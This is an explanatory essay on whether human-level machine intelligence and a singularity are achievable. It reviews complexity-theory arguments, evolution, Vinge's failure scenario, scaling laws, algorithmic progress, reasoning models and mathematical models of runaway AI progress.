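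According to the theorem, no method can do this in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof converts another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, into this one. In that problem, someone supplies examples and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that researchers have tried and failed to solve quickly. Most experts think no fast solution exists.

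If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Dr. Ingenia's fast learning method can't exist, because she could use it to solve the problem quickly. She would feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If any of them beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, she could conclude that there wasn't one.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" which only look human-like until someone tests them properly. They add that dividing cognition into parts would not help, because putting the parts back together would solve the whole problem, which they have shown to be intractable.

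Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the problem is described as learning the distribution of human behavior, but the impossibility proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It leaves open whether some method can learn human behavior.

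He showed how much this matters by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels of the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no machine can learn to label ImageNet, but a neural network did so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average.

Some distributions could be practically impossible to learn. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player writes down a randomly chosen circuit and the other sees only its inputs and outputs. On standard assumptions, the second player can learn almost nothing useful about the circuit in a reasonable time, which is why good codes work. Human behavior, by contrast, is full of patterns. Photographs have edges and objects, and chess moves obey the rules of chess, so a learning method that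 suits those patterns has far less to search through.

Human behavior might still include cases that are hopeless for a machine to learn, since people can carry out nearly any procedure with pencil and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps on the paper. If the data leave out the secret key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the coded message, so failing at this doesn't make a machine less capable than a human.

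*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about a tiny neural network with two hidden units and one output unit. Even for this network, deciding whether any settings fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which makes a fast general method unlikely. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable values. The theorem concerns the worst possible set of examples, and the examples people care about have turned out to be much easier. The theorem still refutes the claim that training is bound to find good settings because they exist.

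The low bar in the theorem also counts against the conclusion drawn from it. A language model picks a plausible next word vastly more often than random guessing would, even if it makes mistakes no person would make. van Rooij and colleagues reply that such successes will not scale to situations of real-world complexity. But their theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and does not specify the length at which learning becomes impractical. That threshold might lie below the complexity of an ordinary conversation or far above that of anything a person ever deals with.

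So the theorem does not show that human-level machine intelligence is out of reach. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved the opposite either, and that nobody has shown human behavior to be easy to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that no one has a procedure that is mathematically guaranteed to succeed, so anyone who calls human-level machine intelligence inevitable in that strict sense is mistaken. People who only think it likely don't need such a guarantee, just as aircraft designers didn't need one.

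### What evolution tells engineers

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution already has, provided that nothing such as a catastrophe interrupts them. Evolution worked without foresight or understanding, whereas engineers have both and can copy evolution's results as well as its methods.

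Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence requires its maker to understand it. It is less convincing as evidence that the task is easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live somewhere it did arise, so they would see that evolution had succeeded even if success was very unlikely.

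A small example shows how this works. Suppose the universe has a trillion planets suitable for life, and consider two possibilities:

| | Intelligence is easy | Intelligence is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it evolves on a suitable planet | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |
| Planets where it evolves | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| Share of intelligent observers who find that it evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |

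Finding intelligent life on a planet picked at random would be overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the discovery would be 100 million times as likely in the easy universe as in the hard one. But people did not pick Earth at random. They would find intelligent life on their own planet in either universe, so if they started out thinking the two equally likely, they should apparently still think so.

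Shulman and Bostrom also considered another rule, because philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Some hold that you should treat yourself as a random draw from all the observers who might have existed. The easy universe has 100 million times as many observers, so your existence favors it by that factor, which fully restores Chalmers's evidence. But this rule also makes you nearly certain of any theory that fills the universe with enough people, before you make any astronomical observations. Chalmers's argument should not depend on such a disputed rule.

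Human observers had to have clever ancestors, so human evolution alone is weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Other animals provide evidence that avoids most of this problem. Octopuses can solve puzzles and learn from experience, but their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only a very simple nervous system. Crows also evolved much of their cleverness separately from apes. Humans could have existed to observe the world even if octopuses and crows had never become clever. If the step from simple nerves to flexible problem-solving were a one-in-a-billion accident, it would be very surprising to see it happen several times on one planet.

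Language and science, however, appeared in only one lineage, so the selection effect could still hide a very improbable step between clever animals, such as octopuses, and people. These animals also share whatever was unusual about Earth and about the first nerve cells, so their success doesn't show how rare those conditions were.

The selection effect also means that evolution may represent much more searching than our own history shows. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed about 10^41 operations, but that counts only a planet where intelligence evolved. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a billion, an engineer who reran the process would need about a billion attempts on average, or 10^50 operations. Engineers would almost certainly find a more direct way, and with trained neural networks they have already skipped most of what evolution did.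 But if they rely on such shortcuts, the evidence that they can succeed comes mostly from how well the shortcuts work.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described in some detail how the singularity might fail to happen, though he still considered it the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. If it didn't happen, he thought a plausible explanation would be that "we never figure out how to 'do the software'".

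In Vinge's 1993 account of how the singularity might fail to happen, the brain turns out to be far more powerful than expected and hardware levels off. In his 2007 account, software fails first, and hardware progress stalls as a result. Companies start ambitious projects to use faster chips, and the projects collapse. Customers then see no reason to buy still faster chips, so manufacturers slow down, even though physics would allow further progress. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because scientists no longer get better computers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and listed its symptoms, which can be compared with the situation at the end of 2026.

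| Symptom Vinge listed | Situation in 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software remains a job for software engineers | AI writes much new code, and engineers still direct and review it | Mostly no |
| Projects that try to exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly | The projects that use the most hardware, the training of large AI models, have kept producing better ones | No |
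| Some failures are so deep that no amount of money can disguise them | Many companies have gained little from AI so far, but the largest developers keep expanding | Not in general |
| Large automation projects fail spectacularly | Some serious failures, including outages at Amazon in March 2026 | Partly |
| Demand for better hardware falls | Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about fifteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025 | Opposite |
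| Manufacturers slow down, and research on materials stagnates | Chip makers keep releasing much faster AI chips | No |
| Entertainment is superb, but huge databases lie idle for want of software | Entertainment is very good, and AI developers train their models on much of the text on the web | Half |
| Strong AI and general-purpose nanotechnology never arrive | No machine yet does the full range of human intellectual work, and no such nanotechnology exists | So far, yes |

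Landgrebe and Smith cite the Amazon outages as an example of what happens when companies deploy AI-written code that ignores how the rest of the system works. They add that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. Vinge gave the example of a worse failure, in which a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system sends a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same time. Such failures become more possible as companies hand more work to AI, but they could happen because the software is good enough for people to trust it with too much.

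Demand for hardware is the most informative symptom because it connects software to chip production in Vinge's chain of events. So far, software that makes good use of fast chips has appeared, demand has risen, and manufacturers have built more chips. This is the opposite of what someone should have expected in 2007 if they believed that nobody would ever learn to "do the software."

The comparison is early, since Vinge set his scene in 2040, with elderly nerds in retirement homes asking where the singularity is. Demand for chips could still fall sharply if the customers that today's chip buyers are counting on never appear. This would look like the start of Vinge's scenario, but it could also be an ordinary investment bust, like the one that ruined many Internet companies in 2000 without doing lasting harm to the Internet. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether more computing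 power was still improving AI systems when the money ran out.

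## Experiments on computing power and new ideas

Researchers can test whether more computing power improves an AI system by training the same kind of system at many sizes and comparing the results. AI companies have planned their spending around such experiments since 2020. But AI has also advanced through inventions, and the dispute is partly about whether these were lucky finds, in which case the next one may never come. If several groups were close to each of them, the need for another invention is a much weaker reason to doubt that a singularity will happen.

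### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Engineers measure its errors with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity. They calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

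At OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable values, on up to 23 billion tokens. All were transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. The loss fell with compute, C, along a curve called a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. Such a curve is a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts the remaining loss by 11 percent. Details such as the depth of the network made little difference.

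Kaplan and McCandlish's team advised developers with ten times more compute to build a model about 5.4 times as large and give it only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that this was bad advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally. They also fitted a more detailed formula:

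L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model built to test the paper's advice, and multiplies N and D by the same factor.

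| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable values | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training operations | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| Typical probability given to the right token | 14.4% | 15.5% | 16.3% |

So ten times more compute adds about one percentage point, and the next tenfold increase adds slightly less. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. Their corrected constants make the gains a little smaller.

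Chinchilla also shows that a modest idea can substitute for a large increase in computing power. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used nearly as much compute, but had four times as many adjustable values and trained on about a fifth of the text. According to the formula, a model with Chinchilla's balance of size and text could have matched Gopher's loss with about 30 percent of Gopher's compute, so correcting the balance was equivalent to roughly tripling the compute.

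### From lower loss to new abilities

Companies paid ten times as much for models that were only one percentage point better at guessing the next token because larger models also turned out to do new things. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki lists some of these new abilities: GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing before it answered. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

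One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill. Suppose that solving equations matters for one token in 10,000. A model that raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1 percent to 99 percent has learned to solve equations, but its loss falls by only 0.0005, which is too little to see on the curve.

Scoring methods can also make steady progress look sudden. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent of such problems, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many apparently sudden abilities came from such all-or-nothing scoring, and that scores with partial credit rose smoothly.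 This makes the jumps less mysterious, but it helps forecasters only if a test for the ability already exists.

Scaling laws therefore support the machine-intelligence claim less directly than they seem to. They predicted the loss well, but the belief that a low enough loss brings human-level machine intelligence is an extrapolation from a series of unexpectedly good results.

### The bitter lesson

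In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion relied on searching through enormous numbers of positions. He described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because building in human knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher.

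In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows. Ideas still matter, because somebody had to invent good ways to search and learn, though people sometimes quote the essay as if ideas were unimportant. Its lesson is that the ideas that succeed are those that can use more compute. Its evidence comes from fields where AI eventually succeeded, so it can't show that every remaining problem has a solution of this kind.

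### Dividing the credit

Several groups have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 230 published models and fitted a scaling law that allows methods to improve over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, or by a factor of about 20,000 over nine years. But they found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

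They credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain. Since gains from different methods multiply, its share of the 20,000-fold total is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20 percent, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. On these figures, the best-known invention in the field made a large contribution, but most of the gain came from other methods.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each had helped. Together these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. That left most of the factor of 20,000 unexplained.

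Gundlach and colleagues argue that some innovations help more as models grow. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that process text one token after another, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, they estimated a gap of about 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017. Later refinements to the transformer gave about the same gain at every size. When they included the effect of scale, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers.

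This is the best experimental evidence that a few ideas matter a great deal. It also means that there is no single way to divide the credit for progress between compute and ideas. Companies got far more from the transformer because they scaled it up, and far more from scaling up because they had the transformer.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) separated the sources of progress differently in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. In their view, it mainly stopped large training runs from breaking down, which made much more compute usable, and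 small experiments can't measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

Most of the work on data consisted of collecting more web pages and filtering them better. This required no breakthrough, and if one company had failed to do it, another would have. A large part of the gain from "ideas" is therefore progress that money and effort produce fairly reliably.

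### Was the transformer a lucky find?

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017). In an LSTM, information about the first word of a page has to pass through every step in between to reach the last word. A transformer uses an operation called attention to combine information from all the tokens directly. During training, it can process all the tokens at once, which suits graphics chips because they do many calculations in parallel.

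Other researchers had already developed most of the transformer's parts. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a translation system in 2014. In 2016 Parikh and colleagues, also at Google, used attention to compare sentences without processing the words in sequence. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that used a different kind of network but also avoided step-by-step processing, for the same reason.

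Later work suggests that more than one design could have succeeded. Gu and Dao's Mamba (2023), a network that carries information forward step by step but can be trained in parallel, matched transformers about twice its size when it had three billion adjustable values. But Gu and Dao had the advantage of knowing how well transformers worked, and researchers had used LSTMs for twenty years without finding anything as good. Still, two large companies were working on the same problem in the same months, so without the transformer, a delay of a few years seems more likely than nobody ever finding such a network.

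### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

The second large invention, the reasoning model, came after companies had scaled up transformers. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. To train one, engineers give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, let it try each problem many times, and adjust its parameters so that successful chains become more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

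The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 1 percent of its attempts has a 15 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 tries. At 20 percent per attempt, the chance is 97 percent. Before scaling produced stronger models, the same idea would have achieved little, because there would have been almost nothing to reinforce. Scaling also made the idea easier to see. According to OpenAI, its researchers noticed that GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning, which led them to train for it.

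Other companies followed within months. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot each published their own methods on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent using reinforcement learning alone. These companies all knew that o1 existed, and a method is much easier to find once you know it exists. But Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had already trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022. Several groups seem to have been close to making this invention.

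Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling experiments and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' losses with their scores on an index that combines many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports his figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
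| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI did not train to reason in this way, had a clearly lower loss but still scored below o1. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on the loss to measure progress, since the loss depends only on the first stage of training.

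Reasoning training seems to have sped up AI progress. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not used reinforcement learning to train for those conditions. If so, the gains were partly limited to the kinds of work companies trained for.

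### Is another idea needed?

Several prominent researchers, including Sutton himself, think AI still lacks something essential. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that language models imitate what people write and have no real goals of their own. He said they also do not find out whether their expectations about the world were right, and they stop learning after release. He expected systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of his bitter lesson. Patel replied afterwards that human writing may be like fossil fuel, a finite resource that is still a necessary step toward something better.

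Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said repeatedly in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by enlarging language models. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text that trains a large language model, and he says the child understands the physical world far better than the model does. He wants machines to learn by predicting what will happen in the world in abstract terms, not in every detail. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, based on this approach.

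His comparison shows that children learn something that text teaches badly, but it is less clear that intellectual work requires this knowledge. A mathematician needs to know less about how cups fall off tables than a domestic robot does.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was beginning again. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalize far worse than people do. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours of practice. He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements, but he thought a machine that learns as well as a person would require a further idea. He expected such a machine within about 5 to 20 years.

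The psychologist Gary Marcus is more skeptical about the methods themselves. He has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training, and that engineers must combine them with explicit symbols and rules. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, he treated its limited improvement as evidence that the gains from scaling were running out. Developers have since gained a lot from models that write and run programs or submit proofs to a checker. Marcus can fairly call that a combination of networks and symbols, although the models learned to use these tools and nobody wrote their knowledge down as rules.

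In 2025, the case that scaling had stopped working looked strong. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how GPT-4.5 disappointed people and headlines declared scaling dead. It also gives a more ordinary explanation for the lack of larger models. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a training run of 10^27 operations, about 50 times the size of GPT-4's, would have occupied around half of them for three months while customers were waiting. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning offered a cheaper way to improve models. A company that stops enlarging its models for these reasons hasn't tested whether enlarging them would work.

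### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* supplied the missing evidence in November 2026. It reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It is below 0.8 for the newest models, and one with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another.

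The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. For a model that starts at a loss of 0.9, a year at the old pace would raise the typical probability of the right token from 40.7 to 41.6 percent, and a year at the new pace would raise it to 47.5 percent.

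This is strong evidence against the view that the first stage of training had stalled. Under a scaling law, steadily growing compute would reduce loss by less each year, so something else must have changed. Compute may have grown much faster than before, methods may have improved, or the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

gw (2026) argued for a mixture of these in *gw's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum. OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and started using its idle compute within a few months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi similarly notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4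 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

A rough calculation supports the idea of catching up. With the exponent from 2020, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 requires (0.91/0.76)^20, or about 37 times as much compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the reported figures for GPT-6 Astra imply 15 to 50 times as many. More compute might therefore explain most of the fall, even though the fall came suddenly at the end. But the exponent came from web text and may be wrong for code, and Astra may not be the model that scored 0.76.

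The data have other weaknesses. thezvi mentions that OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could hide some of the early progress and make the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 model on the same sample and got 0.819, close to the score of one of OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI was evidently not alone in making the improvement, although Microsoft is its long-standing partner, so the check is not fully independent.

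OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research. There is stronger evidence from Anthropic that better methods matter. Sam McCandlish, another leader of the 2020 experiments and a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (2026), he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, also found that extra computing power did not cause a recent doubling in the company's pace of improvement.

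Two leading companies thus seem to have reached the frontier with different mixtures of compute and ideas. This is evidence against the view that faster hardware brings progress by itself, since hardware without the new methods would have achieved much less. It is stronger evidence against the view that progress depends on a single improbable discovery. When companies can make up for a shortage of compute with better methods, and for weaker methods with more compute, the failure of any one idea delays them less.

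None of this shows whether the abilities that Sutton and Sutskever consider missing will come from further progress of the same kind. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears its unknown minimum, with each small fall then bringing a larger gain in intelligence. He may be right, but a real slowdown would then be hard to recognize, because the curve would flatten in both cases. A graph of loss against training compute, which Raschka has asked for, would be more informative than OpenAI's graph of loss against time, because how far new models fall below the old scaling curve would measure what the new methods had contributed.

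## Mathematical models of runaway progress

According to the runaway claim, if researchers built a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work, progress would become explosive because the machine could help design a better one. Good thought this followed almost directly from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. In later writers' equations based on his idea, it follows only under further assumptions, and small changes to those assumptions can turn an explosion into steady growth or a slowdown.

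### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's argument into steps. He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than anybody. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
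- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest gets in the way.

Good had offered only a guess about costs for the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers argued that people will probably build AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible, and companies build today's systems with it, so this step of the argument looks fairly sound.

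The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine.

Chalmers thought this thesis was the most promising target for an opponent, because the gains might shrink to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. No machine in the series would then be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. If the gains shrank more slowly, to 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent (10 percent divided by the number of the generation), intelligence would rise without limit, but a hundredfold rise would take nearly 10^20 generations.

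Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by arguing that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. These objections leave little reason to expect the thesis to hold for 49 generations in a row, though they don't show that it is false.

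Thorstad accepts that progress could be fast for a while, but he doubts that it would continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess programs.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same chess programs have improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Chalmers had conceded that his argument works for some measures of intelligence and fails for others, and neither side has shown which measure is right.

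### Naam's example

The novelist Ramez Naam made the objection about shrinking gains more concrete in two blog posts in early 2014. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

Naam's figure of 70 percent is wrong because he divided by the square root of 2 where he should have multiplied. If the team has intelligence 1 and can build a machine of intelligence 2, it can manage a task of difficulty 2², or 4. The machine is twice as able as the team, so it can manage a task of difficulty 8 and build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The successor is 41 percent more intelligent than the machine that built it.

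His conclusion still holds after the correction. The next machines have intelligence 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the series never exceeds 4. A graph in Naam's second post shows this kind of leveling off.

The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam holds resources fixed, whereas an intelligent machine could obtain more computers, use its existing ones much better, or settle for approximate answers. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, but programs have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. In Naam's example, however, extra resources only raise the level at which the series flattens out. With a thousand times the resources, that level is 4,000.

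Naam's model has a ceiling because each generation of machines in it starts from scratch. If each machine instead builds on its predecessor's work, the work needed to raise intelligence slightly above x is proportional to x. A machine of intelligence x also works at a speed proportional to x, so each small step takes the same time. Intelligence then rises steadily forever, without exploding or halting.

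In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Economists have since tried to measure some of the unknowns.

### The standard model

Economic models usually avoid measuring intelligence. They follow a simpler quantity, A, which is how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. The starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new technology:

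dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- L is research labor, the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and says how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work.
- β (beta) is above 0 and says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples.

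With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. But if AI systems can do the research, better AI also means more researchers. A company with an amount of compute C can run

L = C × A

researchers' worth of AI. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant. Calling it k leaves

dA/dt = k × A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

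The exponent r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each improvement in A then adds more than enough labor to make up for the next idea being harder to find.

Ord notes that this is an explosion in the number of AI researchers, since the equation doesn't include any increase in their individual intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

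If A starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

A = [1 + (1 − r) × k × t]^(1/(1−r))

and for r = 1 it is the ordinary exponential e^(kt). The table sets k to 1 a year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | none |

When r is above 1, A reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1) × k) years, so the date depends on k as well as r. With k at 0.1 a year, A in the last column would reach infinity after 20 years instead of two.

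Explosive and non-explosive growth can also stay close for years. With k at 1, A after three years is about 16 if r is 0.95 and about 26 if r is 1.05. After ten years it is about 3,300 in the first case and a million in the second. A reaches infinity only with the larger r, but a 3,300-fold improvement in ten years would still feel fast.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β instead of r. The two numbers differ, but each is above 1 exactly when the other is. For example, if β is 0.5, a ratio of 1.2 means λ is 0.6 and r is 1.1.

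The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates it from two growth rates. AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at fixed tasks, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07. The table compares this with other published estimates that Tadepalli collected.

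| What researchers measured | Ratio λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI systems at fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
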